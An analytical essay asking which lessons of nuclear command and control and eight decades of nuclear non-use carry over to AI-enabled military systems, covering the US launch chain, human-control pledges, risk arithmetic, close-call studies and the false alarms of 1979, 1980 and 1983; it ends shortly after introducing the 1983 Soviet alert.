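# Do the lessons of nuclear survival apply to automated and AI-enabled military systems?

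## Nuclear command, AI-enabled systems and the test for applying a lesson

No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since the United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945. Since then, warning systems have falsely reported attacks, as a Soviet one did in 1983, and several crises nearly led to war. Historians and officials have long argued about why no one used the weapons again. Armed forces are now putting machine learning into sensors, planning tools and weapons, and people who disagree about those systems all cite this history. Some take it to show that a person must be involved in every decision, others that engineered safeguards work, that deterrence works, or that the world was lucky.

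Nuclear command and control consists of the people, procedures and equipment used to detect an attack, inform leaders, and transmit or withhold an order to use nuclear weapons. An AI-enabled military system is a weapon, sensor network or planning tool in which machine learning does part of the detecting, judging, recommending or acting. Many AI-enabled systems are decision-support systems, which only sort information or recommend actions for a person who formally decides.

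### From sensor to launch crew

Outsiders know the American chain best. *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025) traces it from the first sensor to the launch key, drawing partly on interviews with people who worked in it. If a missile leaves a silo in Russia, infrared sensors on US satellites detect the heat of the rocket plume almost at once. Ground stations process the data and send it to the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) in Colorado, to Strategic Command in Omaha, which runs US nuclear forces, and to the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon. Warning teams at NORAD and Strategic Command then tell their commanders what they see and how confident they are that it is an attack.

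Roughly ten minutes after launch, five ground radars in Greenland, Britain, Alaska, California and Massachusetts can begin tracking the missiles in mid-flight. Radars detect reflected radio waves and infrared satellites detect heat, so whatever causes an error in one should not cause the same error in the other. Warning teams compare the two, but a president under pressure could decide before any radar data arrives.

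Meanwhile, officials are joining a conference call. Robert Kehler, a retired general who once headed Strategic Command, told Knight-Boyle that advisers try to confirm the warning against other intelligence, more senior people join, and the president joins last. If the data point to a massive surprise attack, the president joins immediately. Once the president wants to discuss nuclear strikes, this emergency conference becomes a formal decision conference. The head of Strategic Command explains the options, and a military aide who is always near the president carries a book of strikes that planners prepared in advance. The president can choose one, ask for a new one if there is time, or wait.

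Only the president can order the use of nuclear weapons. Advisers may counsel against the order, but neither the military nor Congress can overrule it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024). The president proves identity with a code on a card, and the command centre turns the order into an encrypted message of about 150 characters, which it can send within a minute. Launch crews take a sealed card from a safe and compare its codes with those in the message. A squadron of 50 land-based missiles has five crews of two officers each, and a crew casts one vote to launch when both its officers turn their keys. Two votes are enough to launch the missiles, even if the other three crews refuse. Land-based missiles can launch about two minutes after the order arrives and submarine missiles after about fifteen, and nobody can recall either kind once launched.

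A missile from Russian territory takes about 30 minutes to reach the United States, and one from a submarine near the coast takes perhaps half that. Analysts estimate that detection, assessment and transmission leave the president less than ten minutes to decide. That estimate assumes launch on warning, which means firing after sensors report an attack but before it lands. The Congressional Research Service notes that a president also has slower options, because bombers can leave their bases early and missiles on submarines might survive a first strike. The ten-minute window is the worst case, but the system's designers had that case in mind.

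The basic arrangement was already in place during the Cold War. *Countdown to Doomsday*, the National Park Service's account of a missile crew from that period, describes the same pairing of satellites and radars and the same single person who could give the order. The full system is much more complicated than this outline. By some estimates, it includes more than 200 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *NC3 Primer on Strategic Warning Decision Support and Adaptive Targeting Subsystems* (2025).

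### Four kinds of human decision step

A human decision step is a point in the chain from detection to firing where a person must act or can refuse. There are four kinds: input, checking, authorising and executing. At an input step, a person turns data into a report, as when the warning team tells its commander how confident it is. At a checking step, a person compares the report with other evidence and can stop or delay it. For example, someone may compare radar with satellite data, or advisers may ask whether an attack makes sense that day. At the authorising step, the president decides whether to give the order. At executing steps, officers then encode the order and crews turn keys.

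People at these steps know different amounts about why an order was given. Kehler said that a head of Strategic Command who got an unexpected call from the president about nuclear weapons would first ask what was going on. An officer at that level sees the warning data and has some basis for refusing an unlawful order. A crew in an underground capsule has neither, because it can use its codes to confirm that the order is genuine but isn't told why the president gave it. An executing step can therefore stop a forged order or an officer acting alone, but it offers very little protection against a real order based on a false alarm. That protection has to come earlier, from the input and checking steps or from the president's own doubts. It is therefore hard to assess a claim that "a human" kept the peace without knowing who that person was and at which step they acted.

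Two phrases from the debate about autonomous weapons can apply across these four kinds. A person is "in the loop" when the system cannot proceed until that person acts. A person is "on the loop" when the system proceeds by itself while the person watches and can step in. If the person does nothing, because of confusion, distraction or failed communications, a weapon with a human on the loop fires, while one with a human in the loop does not. Some air-defence systems have operated with a human on the loop for decades, because an incoming missile a few seconds away leaves no time for a separate approval.

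Neither phrase specifies a step. A president can be fully in the loop at the authorising step even though software has already done all the sorting and most of the checking. The terms used for weapons are no clearer. In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) describes a Pentagon push to put AI into weapons while no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

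### AI in the two settings in late 2026

Public evidence about automation and AI in nuclear warning and command is thin, and the accounts do not quite match. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) explains that US early-warning systems already use semi-automated technology to detect and track launches. The United States is now modernising its whole nuclear warning and command apparatus. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (September 2025), the retired Air Force general Jack Shanahan saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its nuclear command systems or formal decision procedures, but he called AI in neighbouring systems "all but certain". Five months later, more than 60 specialists met for a roundtable in Washington and took it as given that AI was already part of some components of nuclear command. The Federation of American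 Scientists' summary of the meeting, *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), does not name those components.

*Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (Scharre and Depp, 2026) mentions work on AI for the cybersecurity of nuclear command networks. Scharre and Depp also judge that nuclear uses of AI are "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to planning, intelligence analysis and office work. The accounts probably differ mostly over what counts as part of nuclear command. None of them describes any country using AI in authorising the use of nuclear weapons.

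What "AI in nuclear command" would mean varies a great deal. The Washington roundtable sorted the possibilities into eight roles:

- research and development
- situation monitoring, which includes early warning
- support for decision-making
- planning
- communications
- diagnostics and maintenance
- force management, such as training and logistics
- force direction, which at its extreme would be automated launch authority

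Participants worried little about research but saw extreme risks in decision support. Early warning fell between the two, because software that merges sensor data might produce a false alarm or help people recognise one.

Militaries already use AI regularly in conventional war. The Pentagon used it for intelligence analysis and planning in the 2026 Iran war, and similar tools have appeared in Ukraine. In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a new targeting doctrine that opens the way to more use of AI in designating targets, according to internal documents seen by Bloomberg and described in *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire* (Amoussou, 2026). On drones, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command in the autumn, and an internal memo has since set near-term deadlines for establishing it (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines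 to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

The rules for this setting are also changing. Pentagon Directive 3000.09 requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, a phrase that has never had a clear definition. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that President Trump ordered the Pentagon to rewrite the directive in June 2026. Earlier that year, the department had taken coercive measures against the AI company Anthropic, which refused contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons.

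The two settings are separate in law and organisation, but information crosses between them. An AI tool that analyses satellite pictures for a conventional campaign may also shape the intelligence that reaches a nuclear conference. Shanahan worries most that leaders would not know this had happened. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, from September 2026, also says it is unclear what human control amounts to if the people in control depend on AI-generated assessments, or if AI has shortened the time to decide so much that they have to depend on them.

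### What governments have promised

Most official promises of human control concern nuclear weapons. The US Nuclear Posture Review of October 2022 committed the United States to keeping a human in the loop for all actions "critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to start or end nuclear use. A working paper that the United States, Britain and France submitted to the United Nations the same year uses nearly the same wording, but refers to "human control and involvement" instead of a human in the loop. Shanahan notes that the paper does not mention AI. He adds that a draft of the State Department's declaration on responsible military AI contained this commitment, but the published version does not mention nuclear weapons.

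Read literally, the word "informing" extends the promise to the input and checking steps, where a false alarm either gains credibility or loses it. Later commitments are mostly narrower. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their non-binding agreement covers the authorising step but not the earlier ones. Congress wrote the principle of human control into US law as a statement of policy, in Section 1638 of the defence act for fiscal 2025. The Trump administration kept the broader wording. In October 2025 its representative at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva repeated both the American and the three-power commitments, in a statement quoted in the encyclopedia article *Nuclear command and control*. Russia, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea are parties to neither the three-power paper nor the Biden-Xi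 agreement.

Two developments in 2026 could change this. The first is a defence bill, approved by the Senate Armed Services Committee in June, that would forbid the use of AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". This would be a prohibition rather than a statement of policy, but it is again aimed at the authorising step. The committee left out a ban on AI in nuclear targeting that Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed. For conventional weapons, the bill would require that operators can supervise a system and intervene or shut it down, and a human on the loop could satisfy that requirement. By mid-October the full House had passed its own version, but the Senate bill had not moved beyond committee, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026).

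In the other development, Trump and Xi agreed in September to set up a channel on AI safety (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). After they met again in Shenzhen in November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced that both leaders wanted humans involved in any military decision that uses AI, and that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). His remarks go beyond the 2024 agreement because they cover conventional war. They are also vaguer, since Bessent did not mention nuclear weapons or define a major operation, and "involved" could describe a person at any of the four steps. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither government has explained how the understanding will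 work. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) calls for agreements that would turn the broad principle into operational safeguards. Judging by these texts, that work has barely begun.

### A test for transfer

The Washington roundtable called the comparison between AI and nuclear weapons "informative and incomplete". That is fair, but it gives no way to tell which parts of the comparison are informative. A nuclear lesson applies to a new setting when the mechanism behind it still works there. Checking this means establishing which mechanism prevented escalation in the nuclear case, what conditions it needed, and whether those conditions hold in the new setting.

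Two officers must turn their keys together to launch a nuclear missile, and this rule is highly regarded. An air force could copy it by requiring two operators to approve a drone strike on any target that a decision-support system has proposed. This looks like the same safeguard, since both rules require two people to act separately before a weapon fires.

In the missile capsule, the second key stops one officer from launching alone, provided the second officer is free to refuse and the first cannot bypass them. A drone unit can meet those conditions, so the two-person rule transfers well as protection against a rogue operator. The larger worry in the drone unit is that the software has picked out the wrong building. The keys were never a defence against that sort of error, because the missile crew cannot judge the reasons for an order. If both drone operators see the same recommendation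 on the same screen, the second approval adds no new evidence. To catch the mistake, the second operator would need a separate source of information and the time to consult it. The nuclear precedent for that check is the comparison of satellite and radar data, which has conditions of its own.

The answers will sometimes favor the new setting. A planner choosing targets for the following week has time that a president facing a missile warning lacks, so a check that was unworkable in ten minutes may be practical in two days.

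The first question is easy to answer for the keys, because engineers built them for a known purpose. It is much harder to answer for the absence of nuclear war. Nobody designed that outcome, and safeguards, deterrence, human judgement and luck could have produced it, alone or in combination.

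## What non-use since 1945 can prove

The historian Francis Gavin (2020) concludes in *How Dangerous?* that nobody really knows why there has never been a thermonuclear war. He points out that scholars have worked through millions of pages of documents on the First World War and still do not agree on what caused it, and that explaining a war that never happened is harder.

The four common explanations for the non-use of nuclear weapons since 1945 are safeguards, deterrence, human judgement and luck. Each predicts something different about close calls, which are incidents that could have led to nuclear use if further barriers had failed.

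### Four readings

One explanation for non-use is that safeguards such as locks, codes, duplicate sensors and strict procedures caught errors before they did harm. If so, a close call should usually end at a barrier designed to stop it, with other barriers still intact. Real incidents can be hard to judge by this test. In January 1961 a B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and one of its two nuclear bombs began to arm itself. Three safety mechanisms failed, and a low-voltage switch prevented the explosion. Katzenstein (2025), in *The Missiles of 1962*, treats this as partial support for confidence in safeguards, but adds that the same switch failed more than twenty times over the next twenty years.

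On the deterrence reading, nuclear weapons have gone unused since 1945 because states fear retaliation. Gavin summarises the argument of the theorists Kenneth Waltz and Robert Jervis that very few political goals are worth a nuclear war, so states press their claims up to a point and then back off well short of one. John Mearsheimer, quoted in *How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (2019), calls nuclear weapons "the ultimate deterrent". The think tank Defense Priorities argues that nuclear war is always possible but very unlikely because everyone expects it to be terrible, and that a taboo has also developed against using the weapons.

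If fear kept the peace, we would expect leaders to retreat early in a crisis and nuclear-armed rivals to compete less fiercely than other states. The evidence is mostly against the second expectation. *Just Like Yesterday* (2023) reviews four recent books in which Gavin and other writers find that nuclear-armed states, especially the United States, continued to compete. This counts against the strong claim that nuclear weapons transformed international politics, but it is compatible with the weaker claim that fear stopped leaders at the last stage. Neither claim applies well to false alarms, because a leader who believes that missiles are already on their way expects to be retaliating, not starting a war.

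Those who credit human judgement for non-use point to people who declined to act on a false warning or obey a dangerous order. Lewis, Williams and colleagues (2014) argue in *Too Close for Comfort*, a report for the London institute Chatham House, that individuals averted disaster on several occasions, often by disobeying protocol. If this view is right, the record should include close calls in which the equipment or the rules pointed towards escalation and somebody refused to follow them.

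Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, said of its peaceful end that "we lucked out". Hatfield's *Luck in War* contrasts this with the view of a later defence secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, who attributed the outcome of the Cold War to resolve and courage. Luck needs a definition, or it only means that nobody knows the reason. In an interview with the European university alliance CIVICA, the political scientist Benoît Pelopidas separated cases in which control over the weapons explains why no unwanted explosion occurred from cases that required something else, which he counts as luck. Luck in this sense overlaps with human judgement. An officer who breaks the rules and turns out to be right has used judgement, but it is still luck that this officer was on duty, because nobody arranged it.

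All four readings are consistent with non-use since 1945, but luck explains it less well with each passing year, by an amount that can be calculated.

### The arithmetic of 81 clean years

If the risk of nuclear use is the same every year, *p*, and each year is independent of the others, the chance of *n* years without nuclear use is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that chance at 5% and solving for *p* gives the highest annual risk still reasonably compatible with a clean record. The result is very close to 3/*n*, a shortcut called the rule of three. For the 81 years since August 1945, it gives about 3.7% a year. If the risk had been higher, a record this clean would have had less than a 5% chance of occurring.

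Lower risks are a different matter.

| Constant risk per year | Chance of 81 years without nuclear use |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 92% |
| 0.35% | 75% |
| 1% | 44% |
| 3% | 8% |
| 3.7% | 5% |
| 10% | 0.02% |

Two of these rows correspond to published estimates. Katzenstein reports that the forecaster Nate Silver puts the risk of large-scale nuclear war at around 0.35% a year. The engineer Martin Hellman puts it at about 1%, though in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment* he treats this figure as right only to within a factor of about three.

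Someone who in 1945 thought annual risks of nuclear war of 0.1% and 1% equally plausible should now, after 81 years without nuclear war, favour the lower figure by roughly two to one. That is weak evidence for choosing between rates that imply very different futures. *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* (Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, 2018) gives the formula: if events occur at a constant rate λ, the chance of at least one in a period *t* is 1 − exp(−λ*t*). Over the next century, a rate of 1% a year means a 63% chance of nuclear war, while a rate of 0.1% means a chance of about 10%.

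The calculation also rests on doubtful assumptions, one of which is that the risk is constant. Hellman thinks the worst month of the 1962 crisis probably carried more than a tenth of all the risk since 1955. He uses a constant rate anyway because nobody knows when the next such month will come. If the risk varied in a known pattern, 3.7% would be a ceiling on its average over the whole period, and the risk this year could be well above or below it.

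A single crisis can account for most of such an average. President Kennedy later put the odds of war during the 1962 Cuban missile crisis at between one in three and even. If any such war would have turned nuclear, the crisis alone carried as much risk as 81 years with a 0.5% to 0.9% chance of nuclear war in each. Kennedy's national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, put the odds of a nuclear exchange at one in a hundred, or about 0.01% a year over the same period.

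The ceiling also depends slightly on the starting date. Until 1949 only the United States had the bomb, so those years provide no test of mutual deterrence. Hellman counts from 1955, when both superpowers had nuclear arsenals, which raises the ceiling to about 4.2%.

The years are also not independent. Leaders, machines, rivalries and undiscovered faults carry over from one year to the next, and repairs after a scare may make the following years safer. When good or bad conditions persist, 81 years amount to fewer than 81 separate trials, and the true average risk could be higher than the upper bound given by the rule of three.

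Baum and colleagues point out that if a nuclear war had killed everyone, nobody would be left to study the record, so anyone who does study it will find no such war, however great the danger was. If every possible nuclear war would have killed everyone, the absence of one would be worthless as evidence about the risk. But many possible nuclear wars would leave a large number of survivors, who would know about the war. If a war would have left half as many people alive, weighting each possible history by the number of people alive in it reduces the two-to-one preference for the lower risk to about 1.6 to one. Whether to weight histories this way is debatable, but the correction is modest unless the war would have come close to killing everyone.

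The record of non-use since 1945 is decent evidence that the average risk of nuclear use was not very high, but it can't support a more precise estimate. It also reflects the weapons, rivals, leaders and sensors together, so a defence ministry that wants to copy one nuclear safeguard into a drone unit cannot cite 81 years of non-use as a test of that safeguard.

### Why close calls carry more information

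Hellman compares each year to a coin toss in which heads means nuclear war. Every toss so far has come up tails. The chance of heads is hard to estimate from that record alone, but how the coin landed is also evidence. A coin that fell flat every time is probably weighted towards tails, while one that sometimes teetered on its edge gives more reason to worry about the next toss.

His practical example is the supersonic airliner Concorde, which had no fatal accidents until July 2000. That month, debris burst a tyre, the tyre ruptured a fuel tank, and the leaking fuel caught fire and brought the aircraft down. Before then, Concordes had suffered tyre failures at ten to a hundred times the rate of ordinary airliners, and more than a tenth of those failures had pierced a fuel tank. These earlier failures were reason to ground the fleet, even though none had caused a fatal crash.

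Counting close calls does not have this benefit. Suppose there were *k* close calls in *n* years and none led to nuclear use. By the rule of three, the chance that any one of them would have led to nuclear use could be as high as about 3/*k*. Close calls happened at a rate of *k*/*n* a year. Multiplying the two cancels *k* and gives an annual ceiling of about 3/*n*, the same as the record of non-use gives without counting close calls. A long list of close calls could mean that the world is very dangerous, or that its barriers are good and often tested. Telling these apart requires knowing how far each incident went and how many working barriers remained.

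For Concorde, engineers could settle that by inspection, and they could estimate the later steps from fires on other aircraft. Hellman concedes that crises vary by degrees, whereas a pump in a power station either works or fails, and that it is often hard to say which of two crises was more dangerous. He suggests filling in the missing steps with war games that ended badly and with failures of deterrence before the nuclear age, such as the outbreak of war in 1914. These are much looser analogies for a nuclear crisis than a fuel fire on one aircraft is for a fuel fire on another.

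### How close the close calls came

Lewis and colleagues collected 13 cases from 1962 to 2002. Five arose from escalating conflicts, including the 1999 Kargil crisis between India and Pakistan. In four, a warning system or its operators mistook something harmless for an attack. The other four involved a miscommunication, a false signal in a spy case, a military exercise and a failed coup. They conclude from these cases that inadvertent nuclear use is more likely than many people had thought, and that the world has been lucky.

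The French analyst Bruno Tertrais (2017) reached nearly the opposite conclusion from a larger set of cases. In *“On the Brink”—Really?*, he examined 37 alleged crises and 12 technical incidents and found that, with rare exceptions, the people in charge of nuclear weapons were prudent. He placed the incidents on a scale from "not-so-close" to "very distant" and rejected luck as the explanation for non-use.

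Although they disagree about luck, both studies credit people. Lewis and colleagues emphasise individuals who departed from the rules when the system was failing, while Tertrais argues that the people responsible for the weapons generally did their jobs well. The difference matters because an organisation can try to reproduce careful routine but can hardly plan on the right person disobeying.

Neither collection settles the matter. Lewis and colleagues left out the Berlin crisis of 1961 because they were studying misperception and prudent judgement, and they thought deliberate hedging by both sides had driven that crisis. Their list can therefore show that judgement sometimes mattered, but not that it mattered more than deterrence, since cases in which deterrence was decisive were less likely to be included. The larger set consists mostly of mild incidents, which reveal little about the two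 or three worst, where most of the risk probably lies.

Secrecy makes it hard to know how often nuclear weapons have nearly been used. Lewis and colleagues warn that their list of cases may be complete or may be only a small part of the total, and that officials who made mistakes have little reason to disclose them. The list has no case from China, France or North Korea, but that doesn't show that those countries had none, or that the United States and Britain, which have released more information, are more accident-prone.

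Accounts of even a famous and closely studied incident can conflict. In October 1962 American ships dropped depth charges near a Soviet submarine without knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. In one account, summarised by Baum and colleagues, the captain ordered the torpedo readied and another officer, Vasili Arkhipov, refused to permit the launch. In other accounts, Arkhipov helped calm the captain down, but the submarine never came close to firing. Hellman, relying on the first account, suggests a chance of around 25% that the torpedo would have been used, reasoning that one of two officers wanted to use it. If the other accounts are right, that estimate is far too high. The method is also crude, because it treats a disagreement between two people as a coin toss.

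New evidence can change the estimates substantially. At a conference in Havana in 1992, McNamara learned that there had been about 40,000 Soviet troops in Cuba, not the 10,000 that American planners had assumed, and that they had short-range nuclear weapons. Katzenstein recounts that McNamara then put the probability that a US invasion would have led to nuclear war at 99%. Kennedy did not invade, so a believer in deterrence can reply that caution kept the danger hypothetical, but knowledge of these weapons played no part in that caution because nobody in Washington knew they were there.

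Pelopidas, who co-wrote the Chatham House report, thinks that misreading this history is dangerous in itself. *The unbearable lightness of luck* (2017) reviews how people have failed to learn from nuclear crises, with the French interpretation of the 1962 Cuban missile crisis as an acute example. Pelopidas disputes the assumption that the presence of nuclear weapons automatically produces a fear that deters. Leaders who believe they can control a crisis may be readier to enter one. Gavin thinks exaggerated fear of nuclear threats has also done harm by driving the United States to aggressive policies, including the war against Iraq. Both can be right, and erring on the side of caution is not a neutral way to interpret the history.

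### Sagan's test of two theories

In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan tested explanations of nuclear safety without needing a war as evidence. He used formerly classified archives to compare two theories of how organisations handle dangerous technology.

High reliability theory is the academic counterpart of the safeguards reading. In *Advancing Organizational Reliability*, Roberts traces it to research that she, Todd La Porte and Gene Rochlin began at Berkeley in the mid-1980s. Its supporters hold that organisations can prevent serious accidents if they put safety first, build in backups, train people well and learn from mistakes. They think good organisation can make up for individual failings, and Sagan acknowledges, in a passage reproduced in *High reliability organizations* (2019), that they do not assume people are perfectly rational.

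The sociologist Charles Perrow's normal accident theory is more pessimistic. In some systems, the parts interact in ways that nobody can fully foresee, and one failure leads to the next too quickly for anyone to step in. Perrow argued that serious accidents in such systems are bound to happen eventually. Adding safety devices may not help, because each is another part that can interact with the rest.

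American nuclear forces were a hard test for Perrow's theory. Their generous funding, military discipline and overwhelming interest in avoiding an accidental war should have made them reliable, if any organisation could be. Yet Sagan found a long series of lapses. In October 1962, for example, an alarm sent pilots to their aircraft after a guard shot at what turned out to be a bear.

According to Katzenstein, Sagan found strong evidence for both high reliability theory and Perrow's theory of normal accidents. There had been no accidental nuclear war, as the first predicts, but there had been many of the bizarre mishaps that the second predicts. Sagan favoured normal accidents because the organisations actively resisted learning from their errors. Whether an organisation learns is a better test than how many accidents it has, because high reliability depends on learning, and a historian can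 check in the files whether a command investigated a mistake or explained it away. Still, the finding covers only one country's forces and is strongest for a period when the systems were new.

Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009) object that both theories conflate reliability with safety. A component is reliable if it does what its designers specified, and a system is safe if it does no unacceptable harm. A launch crew is reliable if it promptly turns its keys on a genuine order, even when the order rests on a false alarm. Years of smooth drills are therefore weak evidence about the accident that matters most, a mistaken launch.

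### Modelling the probability of nuclear war

Since the outcome has not occurred in a world with two nuclear powers, modellers break the path to war into steps and estimate each one. Hellman's first model, from 2008, covers a crisis like that of 1962. Baum and colleagues set it out as a product of four terms:

- the yearly rate of events that could start such a crisis
- the chance that one of these events becomes a crisis
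- the chance that the crisis leads to the use of a nuclear weapon
- the chance that this use grows into full-scale war

Hellman took the first two terms from history, at 0.06 a year and about one in three. He had no historical data for the other two, so he tried values from 0.1 to 0.5 for each. Multiplying the four terms gives about 0.02% to 0.5% a year. The range comes entirely from the two guessed terms, and even the historical terms rest on only three possible starting events, one of which became a crisis. Baum and colleagues point out that with slightly different luck there might have been one or five such events instead of three.

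Hellman's later estimate of 1% a year rests on a simpler argument, which rules out 10% and 0.1% and settles on the figure between them. He argues that 10% is too high because the world would probably not have lasted this long. He considers 0.1% too low because it would mean that current policies could continue for about a thousand years before disaster became likely. One major crisis in 66 years implies about fifteen in a thousand years, and he thinks at least one of those would surely end in war. The upper limit is sound, but the lower one depends on the disputed odds for 1962. If each crisis carries a one-in-three chance of nuclear war, fifteen of them would almost certainly produce one. At Bundy's one in a hundred, the chance over all fifteen is only 14%, so 0.1% a year no longer looks too low.

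In 2013, Anthony Barrett and colleagues modelled a different route, in which Russia or the United States mistakes a false alarm for an attack. Their model multiplies the yearly rate of false alarms by the chance that each of three successive conferences lets the alarm through. For the last conference, which includes the president, this is the chance of a decision to launch. The three conferences are the checking and authorising steps of the American chain. The model treats calm periods and crises separately, because people are more likely to believe an alarm when they already expect an attack.

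Baum and colleagues combine the two routes. They write the yearly rate of nuclear war as λ<sub>T</sub>*P*<sub>T</sub> + λ<sub>F</sub>*P*<sub>F</sub>. The first product is the rate of threats that might provoke a deliberate first strike, times the chance that one does. The second is the rate at which a state falsely believes that it is under nuclear attack, times the chance that it fires back. They divide these two branches into 14 scenarios. Six begin with a threat: a direct war, a proxy war or a crisis without war, each of which can escalate on purpose or by accident. The other eight begin with a mistaken belief, which might come from a technical glitch, a military exercise or an accidental detonation.

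They also compiled 60 historical incidents, including the one actual nuclear war in 1945, but did not calculate a probability. Doing so would require judging how close each incident came to nuclear war, which they did not attempt, citing the disagreement between Lewis and colleagues and Tertrais. That decision was justified, because Hellman's results change so much with a single disputed number. Scouras, in the same Johns Hopkins collection as Hellman's later chapter, finds that no single method of assessing the risk is adequate and that analysts have to combine several, starting from the history of close calls.

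The model is useful even without numbers because the four readings involve different terms. Deterrence should reduce *P*<sub>T</sub>, the chance that a threat provokes a deliberate strike. Better sensors reduce λ<sub>F</sub>, and people who doubt an alarm reduce *P*<sub>F</sub>. A single policy can lower one term and raise another. Keeping missiles ready to launch at short notice may strengthen deterrence, but it also makes an accidental launch more likely. Whether it makes nuclear war less likely overall depends on which effect is larger, and we cannot tell that from 81 years without nuclear use.

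## What people did when nuclear warning systems failed

Three false alarms provide most of the evidence about how people come to doubt a nuclear warning. In November 1979 a simulated attack appeared on live American warning screens. In June 1980 a faulty component produced reports of missiles that did not exist. In September 1983 Soviet satellites reported an American launch, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the report false. Declassified memos written within days and two reviews for Congress document the American alarms. Most of what outsiders know about the Soviet alarm comes from what Petrov said years later.

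In *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, Hart and Goldwater (1980) described for the Senate how the three American warning conferences worked. Duty officers at NORAD, the Strategic Air Command (SAC) in Nebraska, the Pentagon's command centre and its backup site began with a missile display conference. If NORAD's commander thought a threat was possible, a threat assessment conference brought in more senior people, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. A missile attack conference would have added the president, but by October 1980 nobody had called one.

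### November 1979: a simulated attack on live screens

On 9 November 1979 the warning display at NORAD's headquarters showed a mass Soviet missile attack, and the computers automatically passed the warning to command centres in the United States, Canada and Britain. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), NORAD was testing its computers with software that simulated an attack, and the simulation somehow moved into the regular display. The same publication calls the best-known version of the story, in which someone loaded the wrong tape, a distortion.

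Nobody established how the failure happened. After four months of tests, NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), reported that investigators could not reproduce it, and he left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), by Congress's auditors at the GAO, attributed it to faulty procedure. An operator's mistake is therefore plausible but unproven. People did choose to run tests on the live system, however, and NORAD stopped doing so once it had a separate $16 million test site.

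The fullest official account of the false alarm is a report from Defense Secretary Harold Brown to President Carter, preserved with a cover note in *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, 1979). The display showed more than 200 incoming submarine-launched missiles, and NORAD's staff did not at first recognise the attack as false. In less than a minute, officers at SAC and the Pentagon, who received some sensor data directly, noticed that the data did not match the display. The satellites and radars were working normally, but the satellites had detected no launches and the radars had detected no missiles from submarines. A threat assessment conference ruled the warning false less than six minutes after the first alarm.

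After the false warning, a nuclear strike would still have required a missile attack conference, a decision by the president and action by the launch crews. But fighters had already taken off, and so had the plane from which a president would command a nuclear war, without the president on board.

Other accounts are less reassuring. Brown told Carter that no nuclear forces had gone on higher alert, but according to PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*, missile crews received preliminary launch warnings and bomber crews manned their aircraft. According to another National Security Archive posting, the screens showed 1,400 missiles and NORAD concluded after eight minutes that an attack was under way. That is hard to reconcile with Brown's six minutes. Brown had the best access to the facts but also wanted to defend the system.

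In a 1996 memoir, the former CIA director Robert Gates retold a story he had heard from Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser. A military aide woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report 250 missiles, then called back to say there were 2,200. A minute before Brzezinski planned to call Carter, the aide called again to say that other warning systems showed nothing. The National Security Archive places these calls in November 1979, while Kimball (2019) places them on 3 June 1980. If the story is right, a false warning nearly reached the president by telephone without a missile attack conference being held, so counting conferences understates how far the warning travelled.

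### June 1980: a faulty chip

NORAD constantly tested the lines to the other command posts by sending messages in the same format as a real warning, with zeros for the number of attacking missiles. On 3 June 1980, a faulty chip began randomly replacing some of the zeros with twos.

Brown's memo to Carter, the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), describes a false alarm in which SAC's display showed two missiles, then 200. Within two minutes SAC had ordered its bomber crews to their aircraft to start engines. After six minutes SAC's display showed 2,020 missiles, and after twelve minutes the Pentagon's display showed 200. The Pentagon's display then showed 220 land-based missiles, all marked as already landed.

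SAC called NORAD, whose display showed no launch because it received data that bypassed the faulty chip. Hart and Goldwater found that all the command posts had concluded within minutes that the data were wrong, because the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not fit any pattern an attack would produce, and different posts were seeing different numbers. Even so, it took 33 minutes to end the alert.

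The Pentagon's duty officer called a threat assessment conference mainly to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. But the Pacific Command had a standing procedure to prepare its airborne command post for take-off whenever such a conference met, and the aircraft took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no attack. The barriers between the alarm and a nuclear strike were the same as in November, and nobody used the last one.

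The alarm recurred three days later, while NORAD was running its computers in the same configuration as on 3 June to find the fault. The computers were still connected to the other posts. Engineers had added a program to detect a repeat of the error, but it did not detect this one in time. SAC's crews started their engines again. NORAD immediately reported that it had no confidence in the displays, and the alert ended after 17 minutes.

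### September 1983: the Soviet satellite alert

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Soviet satellites reported that the United States had launched several Minuteman missiles. Petrov judged the report false, and it was later attributed to sun glare on high clouds, according to UPI (2019).

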